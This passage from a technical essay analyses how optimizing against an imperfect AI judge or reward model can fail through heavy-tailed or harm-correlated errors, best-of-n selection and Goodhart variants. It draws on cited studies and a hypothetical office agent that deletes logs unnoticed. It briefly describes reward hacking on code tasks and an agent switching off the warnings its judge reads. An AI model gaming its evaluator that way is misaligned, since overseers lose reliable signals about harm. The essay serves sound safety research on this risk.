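A sample of 16,000 texts is unlikely to contain anything much rarer than 1 in 16,000. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for sequences with a high reward from Starling. The best one scored 2.2377, compared with 0.3329 for the chatbot's usual output, but the chatbot would produce it with a probability of only about e^−1340. Suppose a policy outputs this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the chatbot. Its KL divergence and its gain in average reward are then about

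KL = 0.01 · (ln 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats,

gain = 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.019.

The paper prints 0.02571 for the second product, but the difference does not affect the conclusion. For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could restrict itself to the best 1 in 630,000 of the chatbot's own texts, which would raise the reward far more. A heavy tail requires high rewards that are likely enough under the base policy, and this one was too unlikely. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it does not rule out likelier sequences with higher rewards.

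### Why a light-tailed score can hide a heavy-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues measured the score U but not the texts' true value V, so they had no measure of the error X. If error and value are independent, it is reasonable to infer a light-tailed error from a light-tailed score, because an enormous error would then eventually produce an enormous score.

A harm that the judge misses completely raises the error by as much as it lowers the true value, so it does not change the score. If benefits are light-tailed and harms are heavy-tailed, we should therefore expect a judge that misses harms to have light-tailed scores and heavy-tailed errors.

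If losing the office agent's logs did a million points of harm instead of 100, the Hill estimate and the quantile plot of the scores would stay the same, however large the sample. Estimating the tail of X requires data on the actions' outcomes.

### Newer measurements of scores and errors

A bounded score can also look heavy-tailed when it is not. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) had four language models complete 30,000 prompts each, and a classifier rated the toxicity of every completion from 0 to 1. A standard tail model gave estimates of 1/α between 0.9 and 1.2, as heavy as some of the worst losses in the earlier table. But one model's average rating was about 0.003, so a few ratings close to 1 were hundreds of times the average and looked like a power law. Zhou then converted each rating s to ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit, and the estimates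 fell to between −0.18 and 0, which indicates light tails. This conversion suits a classifier's ratings, but it cannot recover the size of a harm that the ratings did not record.

Zhou's results also show that such estimates need a lot of data. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model seemed to raise 1/α by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. By Zhou's calculation, distinguishing two tails whose values of 1/α differ by 0.1 takes at least about 1,570 observations in each tail, far more than the 12 top-severity errors in Ghafouri's study.

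Hsu and colleagues estimated a separate tail for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But they rescale rewards to between 0 and 1 and apply the Hill formula to the distance from the maximum, so a "heavy" tail means that many responses score close to the maximum. This is a different property from the one that matters for missed harms.

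*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring errors because it compares scores with whether answers were correct. It examines 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, answers in the top eighth of the scores were correct less often than the average answer. All six involved writing code. One of the six involved a Starling reward model the same size as the one that had light-tailed rewards in Kwa and colleagues' tests. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random.

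The spread of the highest scores did not help predict where capping the number of candidates would improve results. On a measure where guessing gets 0.5, the spread got 0.355, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.59. The correctness of the top-scored answers, measured on separate data, got 0.983. A developer can compute the spread from the scores alone, but measuring correctness requires knowing which answers are right. Because each answer counts as either right or wrong, these results measure how often the reward models err at high scores, but not how much harm an error can cause.

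Unequal spread in the scores may explain part of this. In tests of six highly ranked reward models, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often vary more. Incorrect answers can then receive most of the highest scores even though the model ranks most pairs correctly.

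Evaluators can also extrapolate from the worst cases in a test when severe outcomes are too rare to observe. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) evaluates a method that scores how close a system comes to failure on each test input and extrapolates from the highest scores. For all eleven language models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. In theory, it can fail badly whenever the test lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in deployment.

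## What selecting the highest-scored actions does when errors are independent of value

An action's judge score is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the judge's error. Selecting for high scores therefore favours both valuable actions and overrated ones, and the tails of V and X determine which kind is more common among the highest-scored actions. In the simplest case, error and value are independent, so knowing an action's true value would not help predict the judge's error. This assumption fails when the judge misses harms, because its largest errors are then on the worst actions, but the independent case shows the effect of a heavy tail alone.

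### Raising the threshold

Kwa and colleagues proved two theorems about what happens to the average true value of actions that score at least t, E[V | X + V ≥ t], as t grows.

Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. Besides independence, it has three conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. This means that for two independent errors X₁ and X₂, the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows.
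- V has a sufficiently lighter upper tail than X, so that tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to zero for some p > 1.

Under these conditions, E[V | X + V ≥ t] tends to E[V]. In the limit, selection gains nothing over the base policy.

The second condition means that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. This is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail, and power laws and lognormal distributions meet it. If the error X and the true value V both follow power laws, the third condition requires the exponent of V to exceed that of X by more than 1. For example, if X has an exponent of 1.5, the upper tail of V needs an exponent above 2.5. Any V with an upper limit also meets the third condition. The first condition fails for harms with an exponent of 1 or less, unless a physical limit makes their mean finite.

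Theorem 6 covers very light-tailed errors, such as Gaussian errors, for which P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to zero as t grows. If V is independent of X and has a finite mean but no upper limit, then E[V | X + V > t] grows without limit as t grows. Neither of the two theorems covers exponential errors, because their ratio stays constant.

A small example shows all three cases. Suppose half of the base policy's actions have a true value of 0 and half have a true value of 10, so the average is 5. The table gives the average true value of the actions that score above t.

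| Error | t = 11 | t = 20 | t = 50 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, P(X > x) = 1/x² for x of at least 1 | 9.92 | 8.00 | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Exponential, mean 10 | 7.31 | 7.31 | 7.31 | 7.31 |
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 10 | 7.72 | 8.75 | 9.91 | 10.00 |

The power-law judge looks best at the lowest threshold. Half of its errors are below 1.5, so an action that scores above 11 is nearly always worth 10. At a threshold of 1,000, an action worth 10 needs an error of at least 990 to pass, so its true value hardly improves its chances.

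### Why one extreme error beats two moderate values

If an action scores 10, and its error X and true value V both have standard Gaussian distributions, an error of 5 with a true value of 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as an error of 10 with a true value of 0. If X instead has the power law from the table and V stays Gaussian, an error of 10 with a true value of 0 is about 34,000 times as likely as an error of 5 with a true value of 5.

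The difference comes from how much rarer errors become with each additional unit of size. A standard Gaussian exceeds 11 about 40,000 times less often than it exceeds 10. For an exponential with mean 1 the factor is 2.7, and for the power law it is 1.21 and approaches 1 for larger errors.

Theorem 6 follows almost directly. For any value c, actions worth less than c need at least one more unit of error to pass the threshold t than actions worth more than c + 1 do. As t rises, that extra unit becomes arbitrarily unlikely, so the share of selected actions worth less than c shrinks toward zero. Since this holds for every c, the average value of the selected actions grows without bound.

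For Theorem 5, Kwa and colleagues divide the possible true values into four ranges, using a margin h that grows with t, but slowly.

1. If V is below −h, the action is rare to begin with, and it needs an even larger error than usual to pass.
2. If V is between −h and h, all actions have nearly the same chance of passing, because the tail of X is almost flat over such a short distance. With the power law above, t = 1,000 and h = 10, their chances differ from that of an action worth 0 by at most about 2%.
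3. If V is between h and t − h, both the value and the error have to be fairly large. For a subexponential error, this is much rarer than a single huge error.
4. If V is above t − h, the true value reaches the threshold almost by itself, which is too rare because V has the lighter tail.

Only the second range matters in the limit, and there selection leaves the distribution of true values almost unchanged.

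When errors are independent of value, selection also cannot push the average true value below the base average, no matter how heavy the tails are. A more valuable action needs a smaller error to pass the threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as a less valuable one. "Catastrophic" Goodhart in Theorem 5 therefore means that optimization fails to raise the average true value, not that it lowers it. The office agent's average fell from 5.03 to −91 when the threshold rose from 5 to 8. This was possible only because the judge's error depended on the action's value.

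### Best-of-n in simulation

Best-of-n has no fixed threshold, but the winning score rises with n, so it behaves similarly to selection above a rising threshold. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with independent error X and true value V for n from 1 to 65,536. The true value had twice the standard deviation of the error, except in one case where the error's variance was infinite. So among ordinary actions, most of the variation in scores came from real differences in value.

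With Gaussian errors, the true value of the selected action rose over the whole range of n. Three heavy-tailed error distributions (a lognormal and Student t-distributions with 3 and 5 degrees of freedom), each paired with two distributions of true value, gave six combinations. In five of them, the true value rose at first and began to fall at an n of around 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, it peaked only near the end of the range. With Lévy-distributed errors, which have a tail exponent of 0.5, selection never produced a noticeable gain.

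A t-distribution has a power-law tail whose exponent equals its degrees of freedom, so t-distributions with 3 and 5 degrees of freedom have much lighter tails than the real losses above. The Lévy distribution's exponent is close to the estimates for nuclear accidents and cryptocurrency bridges.

When errors are light-tailed, sampling more actions is safe but not necessarily worthwhile. If the error X and the true value V are both standard Gaussians, the highest-scored of 100 actions has an average true value of 1.8, and the highest-scored of a million has an average of 3.4.

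### A formula for best-of-n

Gui and colleagues use an exact formula from earlier work to locate the point where more draws begin to hurt. Give each action a quantile u, which is the share of the base policy's actions that score lower. Let Q(u) be the average true value of actions at that quantile. If no two actions tie, the quantiles of n random draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A draw at quantile u wins if the other n − 1 draws all lie below it, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws can be the winner. The winner's quantile therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average true value of the selected action is

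V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, integrated from 0 to 1.

The weight above a quantile u is 1 − uⁿ. For n = 64 and u = 0.99, this is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%, so the top 1% of actions influences the result about as much as the other 99% together. In the office example, Q is 6 up to the 99th percentile and −91 above it, so the formula gives an average of −40 for best-of-64.

The formula depends only on the order of the scores, so if a developer compresses a judge's scores, for example by taking logarithms, their tail changes but best-of-n still makes the same choices.

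The formula also gives the benefit of one more draw:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ · (1 − u) dQ(u).

A new draw changes the outcome only if it beats the current best. The best score moves from below quantile u to above it when the first n draws lie below u and the new one lies above, which has probability uⁿ(1 − u). This probability is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so whether going from 99 to 100 draws helps depends mainly on whether Q is still rising near the 99th percentile. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) never has more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, more draws never hurt. If Q rises and then falls, so does V(n), and the best n is the first at which another draw doesn't help.

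### Three kinds of error when value is bounded

Gui and colleagues then assume that the true value is bounded and that the judge adds an independent error. The limit of V(n) depends on λ, the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the tail:

m(λ) = E[V · e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

This is an average over the base policy's actions that gives better actions more weight, and λ sets how much more. An extreme score can come from a high true value or a large error, and λ measures how much less likely each additional unit of error is.

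- For Gaussian errors, λ grows without limit, and V(n) approaches the highest possible true value.
- For Laplace errors, which are exponential in both directions, λ is a positive constant. V(n) levels off between the base average and the maximum. In the earlier example λ is 1/10, which gives the 7.31 in the table.
- For heavy-tailed errors such as power laws and lognormals, λ is zero. V(n) returns to the base average.

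They also prove that V(n) never falls if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, meaning it curves downward or is straight. For any other error density, Q falls somewhere for at least one two-valued distribution of true values.

To look for λ, a developer can take actions already known to be bad and plot the logarithm of the share that score above s against s. The curve steepens with Gaussian errors, approaches a straight line with Laplace errors and flattens with heavy-tailed errors.

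When errors are heavy-tailed, the expected value of the selected action can peak at a small number of candidates, n. Gui and colleagues calculated the best n for actions that are equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, with errors from t-distributions. It was 5 for a tail exponent of 1, 11 for an exponent of 3, and 22 to 24 for an exponent of 5. Tripling the size of the errors lowered the peak value but barely changed the best n. If judge errors had exponents near 1, like many of the losses above, even a handful of candidates could be too many.

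### Tests on synthetic errors

To test the theory, Gui and colleagues simulated 162 settings, one for each combination of three distributions of true value, nine kinds of error and six correlations between score and value, from 0.5 to 0.95. They simulated 20,000 sets of candidates in each setting, with n up to 512.

In 24 of the 54 settings where the true value was uniform over a bounded range, it clearly began to fall as n grew. These were exactly the settings with t-distributed errors of exponent 2.5, 3, 4 or 6. The true value improved steadily with Gaussian errors and never clearly fell with Laplace errors. Errors with an exponent of 30 are also heavy-tailed, but with them the true value was still rising at n = 512. Its advantage over the base average eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/30), so the fall comes far outside the tested range.

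A better judge delays the downturn but doesn't prevent it. For an exponent of 2.5, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the loss between the peak and n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value.

The other two distributions gave 28 downturns for two-valued actions and 17 for Gaussian values, again with none for Gaussian errors. The theorem does not cover Gaussian values because they are unbounded, so an extreme score can also come from an extreme true value.

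### Defects too rare to appear in a test

Suppose two judges have the same Q except in the top fraction d of scores. Best-of-n selects from that fraction with probability 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, which is at most n·d. Gui and colleagues conclude that V(n) can differ between the judges by at most n·d times the range of true values. A defect in the top 1 in 10,000 scores affects about 1% of selections at n = 100 and 63% at n = 10,000. Such a defect is hard to notice until n approaches 1/d.

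Therefore, no test with up to K draws can rule out a decline with more draws. As the number of draws grows without limit, the average value of the selected action returns to the base average even if the judge's errors are Gaussian except for a tiny, randomly chosen share that comes from a power law. Halving that share only doubles the number of draws for which the problem is sure to stay hidden.

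The bound is reassuring only when the range of true values is small. Suppose one action in a million does ten million points of harm and always gets the top score. Best-of-100 would select it about once in 10,000 uses, so a test of 1,000 selections would probably miss it. The average loss would still be about 1,000 points per use, 100 times the base policy's loss from this action. This is the largest increase best-of-100 can cause, since it makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base policy.

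### Tests on real answers

Real reward models failed much less often than simulated ones with heavy-tailed errors. Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 256 answers to each of 500 competition math problems and 1,319 school math problems. Four reward models scored the answers. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically clear decline up to n = 256.

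The one clear decline came when a reward model called Tulu scored the competition answers without the questions. The share of correct selections peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 6 percentage points by n = 256. Replacing each question with a placeholder in the usual chat format removed the clear decline, so the unusual format may have mattered more than the missing question.

The other experiment used existing answers from four 2024 models, with 32 answers per question. The 6 failures among 65 combinations of reward model and task came from this experiment, and all were in code generation. One of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, fits the pattern of a rise followed by a fall. Its accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at n = 32. Three others were clearly harmful from the start, and choosing the highest-scored of 32 programs was 7.6 to 17.1 points worse than choosing one at random.

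Independent errors never take selection below the base average, so they cannot produce that last result. The errors of these three models must depend on whether a program is correct. Gui and colleagues show one way this can happen. When errors vary most for bad answers, selection can do worse than chance even if the errors are Gaussian. The top-scored incorrect programs were also more polished than other incorrect ones, in that they were about 13% longer and more likely to parse without errors, but they were less likely to contain examples or checks.

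The failures depended on which model wrote the programs. The Llama 3 8B programs that Eurus scored highest were correct 13 points more often than that model's average program, but Claude 3 Haiku's top-scored programs were correct 12.7 points less often than its average. So a value of n that is safe for one base policy may be unsafe for another.

Gui and colleagues also tried choosing a limit on the number of candidates, n, from half of the questions and testing it on the other half. In the six failing combinations, this raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using 32 candidates. A rule that favours high-ranked answers without always taking the top one raised accuracy by the same amount. A reward model's pairwise accuracy, which is how often it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, predicted the failures almost as well as checking the top scores did, so an ordinary accuracy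 test would have caught most of them.

### When incorrect answers vary more

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives a formula for where a decline begins when answers are simply correct or incorrect. Suppose the scores of correct answers are Gaussian with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of incorrect answers with μw and σw. The highest of n Gaussian scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, the two maxima meet where

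μc + σc · √(2 ln n) = μw + σw · √(2 ln n), which gives n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

The reward model RAMO provides a worked value. On school mathematics problems answered by Llama 3 8B, correct answers had a mean score of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49, and incorrect ones a mean of −4 and a variance of 1.4. The standard deviations are 0.70 and 1.18, so

n* = exp( 1.2² / (2 · 0.483²) ) = exp(3.08) ≈ 22.

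This is a rough scale rather than the exact optimum, and it is very sensitive to the spreads. For the smallest Skywork reward model, the same calculation gives about 280 on these problems. On competition problems answered by Pythia-12B, where the two spreads are nearly equal, it gives more than 10⁴⁸.

The researchers tested six reward models on 2,878 pairs of a problem and an answering model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. In 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher mean score and incorrect answers had a larger score variance, a combination that eventually makes accuracy decline as more answers are drawn. Drawing more answers still improved accuracy overall. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy rose from 32.6% with n = 32 answers to 37.3% with n = 8,192. On the problems where the researchers identified reward hacking, it fell from 15.8% to 3.7%.

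They also developed a stopping rule that works without knowing which answers are correct. It fits two Gaussians to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops once n passes the estimated n*. For the same Skywork model, this saved 28% of the draws at the largest n with almost no change in overall accuracy. On the reward-hacking problems, accuracy fell only to 7.9%. The rule would probably not protect against harms the judge misses, because an action with such a harm gets the score of a good action and the fit would count it among the correct answers.

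### Best-of-Tails and another meaning of "heavy tail"

Best-of-Tails, the method of Hsu and colleagues, adjusts how strongly to favour high scores for each prompt. It rescales the scores r to between 0 and 1, and then picks one of the n candidates with a probability proportional to

w(r) = [1 + (α − 1) · r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)).

Here λ is a setting the developer chooses, unrelated to the rate above. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes e^(r/λ), which strongly favours the top scores. At α = 2 it is 1 + r/λ, which favours them only mildly. With λ = 0.1, a candidate scoring 1 is 148 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5 in the limit α → 1, but only 1.8 times as likely at α = 2.

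Best-of-Tails sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ is a Hill estimate from the prompt's own scores and κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts. Hsu and colleagues tested it on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions with up to 1,024 candidates. Ordinary best-of-n tended to improve and then decline, while the cautious rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails did better than the cautious rule and avoided the decline.

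Hsu and colleagues' advice to be cautious when tails are heavy resembles Theorem 5, but their tails describe how many scores lie near the maximum, not how large the judge's errors are. They model the chance that a score lies within a distance s of the maximum as s^(1/κ), and call the tail heavy when κ is large. For example, 10% of candidates score within 0.01 of the maximum when κ = 2, but only 1 in 10,000 do when κ = 0.5. If a few harmful shortcuts are the only actions that score close to the maximum, the tail can therefore count as light, and their advice would then be to favour the top scores strongly.

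## Extremal Goodhart: when the judge errs most on the most harmful actions

When a judge's errors grow with harm, optimization can make a policy worse than it was at the start, as happened with the office agent, even if the errors aren't heavy-tailed. If the errors are independent of value, the worst outcome is that optimization fails to improve the policy.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) builds on an earlier proposal by Garrabrant and distinguishes four ways a measure stops tracking a goal once someone optimizes the measure.

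- Regressional: a high score comes partly from value and partly from error, so selecting for the score also selects for error. Independent errors have this effect.
- Extremal: optimization reaches unusual cases in which the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the optimizer changes the measure by a route that bypasses the goal, as when a teacher alters grades. An office agent would do this by switching off the warnings that the judge reads.
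- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the measure. A software vendor might write its documentation so that the judge predicts good results from installing the product.

The link between height and basketball ability is an example of extremal Goodhart. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk. His height came from a pituitary disorder, unlike that of most tall people.

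Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this failure can happen. In model insufficiency, the measure relies on an approximation that fits ordinary cases and gets worse away from them. For example, a judge may have learned that deleting old files is harmless, which is true of almost all of them. In a change of regime, a different process produces the outcomes at the extreme. An agent may enter a new regime when it starts using administrator rights, because its mistakes then affect every user. More data on ordinary actions can improve an approximation, but it contains no information about a regime that ordinary actions never enter.

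### Why a judge's errors would grow with harm

People mostly avoid actions they know to be disastrous, so such actions are probably rare in the data from which a judge learns about consequences. Its predictions about them will then vary more, in both directions, and optimization selects the actions that the judge overrates.

Severe harms also often result from long causal chains. A judge that predicts each step correctly 90% of the time will correctly predict a ten-step consequence only 35% of the time. Deleting the logs frees disk space in one step, but it leads to the failed audit only after many steps.

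When the judge misses an action's harm, it scores the action on its benefit alone. Suppose 1% of actions are dangerous and the judge misses the harm in 6% of those, so 0.06% of all actions carry a missed harm. Let benefits be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and let dangerous actions average one point more benefit than the rest, as shortcuts might. If the judge makes no other mistakes and the harms it does notice are large, actions with missed harms make up 2.5% of those scoring above 4 and 6.3% of those scoring above 5. Without the extra point of benefit, their share would stay at 0.06%. The size of the missed harms doesn't affect any of these shares.

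### A worked example with light tails

Now suppose the judge is right on average about every kind of action, but less precise about dangerous ones. Of the base policy's actions, 99% are safe and have a true value of 0, and the judge's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% are dangerous and have a true value of −5, and the judge's errors on them have a standard deviation of 3. All errors are Gaussian.

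| Actions scoring above | Share of base actions that pass | Dangerous share | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| no threshold | all | 1% | −0.05 |
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.1% | −0.005 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 0.4% | −0.02 |
| 3 | 1 in 730 | 3% | −0.14 |
| 4 | 1 in 22,000 | 30% | −1.5 |
| 5 | 1 in 220,000 | 94% | −4.7 |

Mild selection helps because most dangerous actions score badly. But at a threshold of 2.5, the dangerous share is back to 1%. A safe action then needs an error of 2.5 to pass and a dangerous one needs an error of 7.5, each of which is 2.5 standard deviations for its type of action. Above that threshold, dangerous actions are more likely to pass than safe ones. To score above 5, a safe action needs an error of five standard deviations, but a dangerous one needs only 3.3.

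A developer who tried thresholds up to 2 would find that each one improved on the base policy. Best-of-n typically reaches scores above 4 only when n is in the tens of thousands, so a moderate search is still safe in this example.

### Selection ends where the errors vary most

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose true values lie in a bounded range, and the judge's error on an action of value v is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v). If σ is continuous and largest at a single value that the base policy can produce, the average true value of the action best-of-n selects approaches that value as n grows. If that value is below the base policy's average, best-of-n eventually does worse than choosing at random.

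The reason is visible in the logarithm of the probability density of a score s for an action of value v:

ln p(s | v) = −s² / (2σ(v)²) + s · v / σ(v)² + terms that do not grow with s.

If σ is the same for all actions, the s² term is too, so the next term favours high values. If σ varies between actions, the s² term, which depends only on the spread of the errors, outgrows the other terms.

Gui and colleagues tested this in simulation with true values spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. When the errors on the best actions varied 7.4 times as much as those on the worst, the true value was still rising at n = 512 in all six settings. They also tested errors that varied most on the worst actions. There, when the overall correlation between score and value was between 0.5 and 0.8, the true value peaked at an n between 4 and 32 and then fell by 0.60 to 1.94. The largest fall is greater than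 the maximum true value of 1.73, so in that setting the true value must have ended below the base average of 0. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, the true value did not clearly fall at any n up to 512.

One of the failing judges ranked 83% of pairs correctly. An ordinary accuracy test would probably have passed it.

Errors proportional to the size of the consequence have a similar effect when the worst harm is larger than the greatest benefit. For example, if a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 50% of the true value, a harmful action worth −1,000 and a good one worth 10 are equally likely to score above 20.2, at about 1 in 50. At higher thresholds, the harmful action is more likely to pass. With errors of 10%, the two probabilities are still equal at 20.2, but each is only about 1 in 10²⁴, so although the theorem holds for both judges, only the less precise one is dangerous in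 practice.

Making a judge more accurate can reduce the gain from selection. Kwa and colleagues give an example with standard Gaussian true values and Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2. If every action has such an error, the average true value of actions that score above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises, reaching about 2.1 at a threshold of 10. If the error is removed from every action worth less than −1 or more than 1, the judge scores the best and worst actions perfectly, but the average at a threshold of 10 drops to about 0.6. This happens because actions truly worth 10 are far rarer than mediocre actions with an error of nearly 10. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the average tends to 0 as the threshold rises, but the limit is 1, because among the actions with errors, a more valuable one needs a smaller error to reach the threshold. If only actions worth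 between −3 and −1 had errors, the limit would be −1, which is below the average without selection.

Selection can favor harmful actions even when the judge's errors have the same spread at every true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct errors that have a mean of zero and the same variance at every true value, but a thicker tail at lower true values. Selection then drives the average true value toward minus infinity.

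Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, calculate how fast such a fall can be. In their example, true values are exponential with a minimum of 0, the errors follow a power law overall, and less valuable actions tend to have larger errors. The average true value of the selected actions falls toward 0 as the selection threshold rises. At a given threshold, the average is lower when the errors have a lighter tail, because fewer actions pass. This difference seems to contradict the usual warning about heavy tails, but it disappears when optimization is measured by the share of actions that pass. The top 1 in 1,000 actions have an average true value of about 0.001, whatever the power law's exponent.

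### Harms that the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model without probabilities to show how optimizing a score can sacrifice what the score omits. In the model, people want more of each of several features of the world, but a limited resource restricts how much of everything is possible at once. The score includes only some of these features. For example, a recommendation system might optimize advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not content diversity or community well-being.

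They prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every feature omitted from the score ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the optimizer could lower that feature and use the freed resource to raise one that is in the score. For Chen and colleagues' judge, the omitted features are the harms that no written policy covers.

The final state is not necessarily worse than the starting point. Neth illustrates this in *Against Proxy Optimization* with two features, x and y, that cannot fall below 0 and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The true value is x + y, but the score is x alone. Optimization ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of about 4.25. This is a loss for a world that started at (3, 3), where the true value was 6, but a small gain for one that started at (2, 2), where it was 4.

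Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the true value falls below any chosen level, provided an omitted feature can fall low enough. Neth objects that in reality the feature may not be able to fall so far. The condition also excludes every measure of value that has a lower limit, although optimization can clearly do damage under such measures too. Neth proposes a different condition. Suppose some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Then complete optimization must end in a world worse than today's. This condition seems plausible if the omitted feature is whether the company's records survive, since no amount of free disk space would make up for losing them all.

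A more basic objection is that the model assumes raising any feature always uses up some of the resource, so improving one feature can never reduce the amount needed to improve another. In a real company, well-kept records save work later, and an agent that optimizes for productivity alone would have a reason to keep them. The model also assumes that the score always omits the same features. A language model's score may reflect the danger to an audit in one case but not in the next, so the theorem applies best to kinds of harm that the score never reflects.

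### Running out of harmless gains

Suppose the office agent's policy consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, where x is how often it deletes temporary files and y is how often it deletes old logs. The judge's score is 3x + y, but the true value is 3x − 8y. Training starts with both at zero and moves in the direction that raises the score fastest, so x grows three times as fast as y. When x reaches 1, y is 1/3, and the true value has risen from 0 to 0.33. After that, the agent can raise its score only by deleting logs more often, and the true value falls to −5 as y reaches 1.

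Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same geometry applies more generally. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If there are finitely many states and actions, the possible policies form a shape with flat faces, and both the score and the true value change at a constant rate along any straight line through it. If the directions in which the two rise fastest are less than 90 degrees apart, training at first raises both. Each time training reaches a new face, it has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true value.

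The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,400 simulated cases, which included grid worlds and randomly generated environments. That frequency depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it does not estimate how often this would happen with judges of real agents. Smaller angles between the score and the true reward led to fewer falls.

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a stopping rule for developers who know an upper limit θ on this angle. The rule stops training when the score's increase per unit of distance moved is less than sin θ times its maximum rate. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but stopping early missed an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

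In the office example, the angle is 88 degrees. A developer who knew this would stop at the best point, where x reaches 1, but one who didn't know about the harm might think the judge nearly perfect. If that developer assumed any limit below 18 degrees, the rule would let training continue to −5. To set the limit correctly, the developer needs to know about the harm the judge misses.

### When errors tied to harm do no damage

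A judge can overrate the worst actions the most and still be safe to optimize. Suppose it scores every action, good or bad, at half its true value, plus a small random error. It overrates the worst actions the most, but it still ranks actions almost correctly.

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove a general result for cases like this, in which value and error are jointly Gaussian. If the true value V varies more than the error X, then for large thresholds t

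E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (Var V + Cov(V, X)) / Var U.

The average true value grows in proportion to the threshold, whether the covariance is positive or negative. If V has a variance of 1 and the random part of the error has a variance of 0.1, the factor for the judge that foresees half of everything is 0.5/0.35 ≈ 1.43, so the selected actions are on average better than their scores. The growth is proportional because, when the error and V are jointly Gaussian, the error's average changes with V but its spread does not. Selection ends on the worst actions only if the judge sometimes rates them very highly, and does so more often than it rates good actions equally highly.

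Severe harms may also be easier to see. In the worked example, raise the harm from 5 to 50 and leave the spread of the errors at 3. The dangerous actions then don't gain the advantage until the threshold reaches 25, a score that neither kind of action would ever reach in practice. In general, for a harm D and errors on dangerous actions that vary k times as much as those on safe ones, the crossing is at

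t = D / (k − 1).

If k rises to 30 when the harm is 50, the crossing drops to 1.7. The danger therefore depends on whether the judge's uncertainty grows as fast as the harm.

The evidence is mixed. Ghafouri's judges did better on the few most severe errors, but *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* found that scores usually vary more for incorrect answers. Even so, selection rarely did worse than chance in the tests by Gui and colleagues. An answer is either correct or incorrect, so the results for reward models cannot show whether a judge's errors grow with the size of a harm.

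### What evidence would decide it

A direct test would score large sets of harmful and harmless actions and compare how often each kind reaches the highest scores. For answers that are either right or wrong, Gui and colleagues show that this comparison determines which kind selection ends up picking. The share of correct answers at a given score depends only on the base rate and on how much likelier a correct answer is to get that score than an incorrect one. If this ratio tends to zero at high scores, strong enough selection for high scores will almost always pick incorrect answers, however well the judge ranks ordinary ones.

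In the worked example, testing 10,000 dangerous and 10,000 safe actions would be enough to show the problem, since about 38 of the dangerous ones and 13 of the safe ones would score above 3. A test with 100 of each would probably find none above 3. It could still show the unequal spread, because 100 dangerous actions are enough to estimate their standard deviation, which is 3, to within about 0.4. But checking the spread instead relies on the errors being Gaussian, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction would pass that check.

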